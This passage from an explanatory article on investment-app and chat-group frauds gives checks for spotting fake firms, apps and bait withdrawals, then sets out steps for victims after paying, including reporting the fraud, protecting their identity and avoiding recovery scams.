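| A text or advertisement arrives | Call the firm it names, on a number from an official register or an old statement | A web search may show a number planted by fraudsters |
| The group seems convincing | Describe it to somebody who is not a member | The friend may be tempted to join too |
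| The leaders report a profit | Compare the claimed price with the share's range that day | A possible price does not prove that anyone made the trade |
| A company appears | Look for its investment licence in the regulator's register | Fraudsters may use the name of a licensed firm |
| The leaders share news articles | Look for original reporting by a journalist | Fraudsters also build fake news sites |
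| The app is in an official store | Compare the publisher with the licensed company | Fraudsters can publish under a stolen identity |
| The balance grows | Try to withdraw all of the money | The operators may invent a fee or a delay |

The most useful check is probably the register of a regulator that licenses investment firms in the customer's own country, because the fraudsters do not control it. The American register of money services businesses (MSBs) is not enough. If the company is missing from the right register, the customer should not pay. If it is listed, the customer should call the number in the register and ask whether the app and the chat group belong to the firm, because a search for the name alone would not expose someone impersonating a real firm.

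A store listing proves very little, as the Ledger case showed. The Block's *Fake Ledger app on Apple App Store linked to $9.5M crypto theft* reports that Ledger tells customers to download its software only from its own website. That advice works for an established company, but OPCOPRO's website and app belonged to the same people, so checking one against the other would not have exposed the fraud.

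Which? suggests checking when the developer last updated an app and how many people have downloaded it, but these clues are weak against an organised fraud. A new fake app will show a recent update, and the fake share-news app that Group-IB found had more than a thousand downloads before Google removed it. Apple does not publish download numbers.

A successful withdrawal is the most misleading reassurance, because fraudsters commonly allow small withdrawals early on. Suppose a cautious customer deposits $1,000, asks for $200 back, and receives it the next day. He then deposits another $20,000. The operators have obtained that deposit by returning $200 of his own money. Check Point does not say whether OPCOPRO ever paid anyone. Withdrawing the whole balance is a stronger test, but the money is already at risk by then. Even a full refund of a small deposit could be bait for a larger one.

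Talking to a sceptical outsider, such as a brother or neighbour, could weaken the group's influence, as one truthful partner did in Asch's experiments. Group leaders who ask members to keep the opportunity secret remove that protection.

### After paying or sending documents

Someone who has paid should call the bank at once, on the number printed on the card, and ask it to stop or recall the transfer. If the payment was in cryptocurrency, the exchange needs the receiving address and the transaction number, and may be able to alert other exchanges before the coins are cashed out.

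The victim should then save the evidence, ideally before telling the group that he suspects anything, because the administrators can remove him from the chat and the operators can use their server to blank the app. His police report should include the full chat, the members' phone numbers, the account details for each payment and screenshots of the app. Victims in Scotland should call the police on 101, and those elsewhere in Britain can use Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud. American victims can use the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

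He should also refuse to pay anything more to release the balance. Sophos describes a victim who paid a 20% "tax" to withdraw his funds. The fraudsters then told him the funds had been hacked and he needed to deposit another 20%. For someone who had put in $5,000 and saw $23,500 on the screen, two such payments would total $9,400, nearly twice the original loss.

Someone who sent only an identity document also needs to protect himself. He can ask the issuing authority whether to replace it, and ask his phone company to add a password or PIN so that a stranger cannot easily move his number to another SIM card. In countries with credit bureaus, he can ask them to block or flag new applications in his name. If his employer's help desk might accept the document as proof of identity, his employer should know. Criminals may still be able to use the copy after these steps, so he should keep watching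 for loans or accounts he did not open.

Victims may next hear from someone offering to recover their money. The FBI received about 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. The average of roughly $133,000 per complaint seems very high for recovery fees alone, so the total may include money lost in the first fraud. A caller who can quote the exact balance from the app may have gotten it from the operators' records.

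Police do not charge victims a fee to recover stolen money. A private firm may be able to trace cryptocurrency on the public ledger, but tracing it does not give the firm the power to take it back. Recovering it usually requires help from an exchange or the coin's issuer, and often a court order. Anyone who promises to recover the money in return for an advance payment, or asks for a wallet's recovery phrase, is almost certainly running another fraud.
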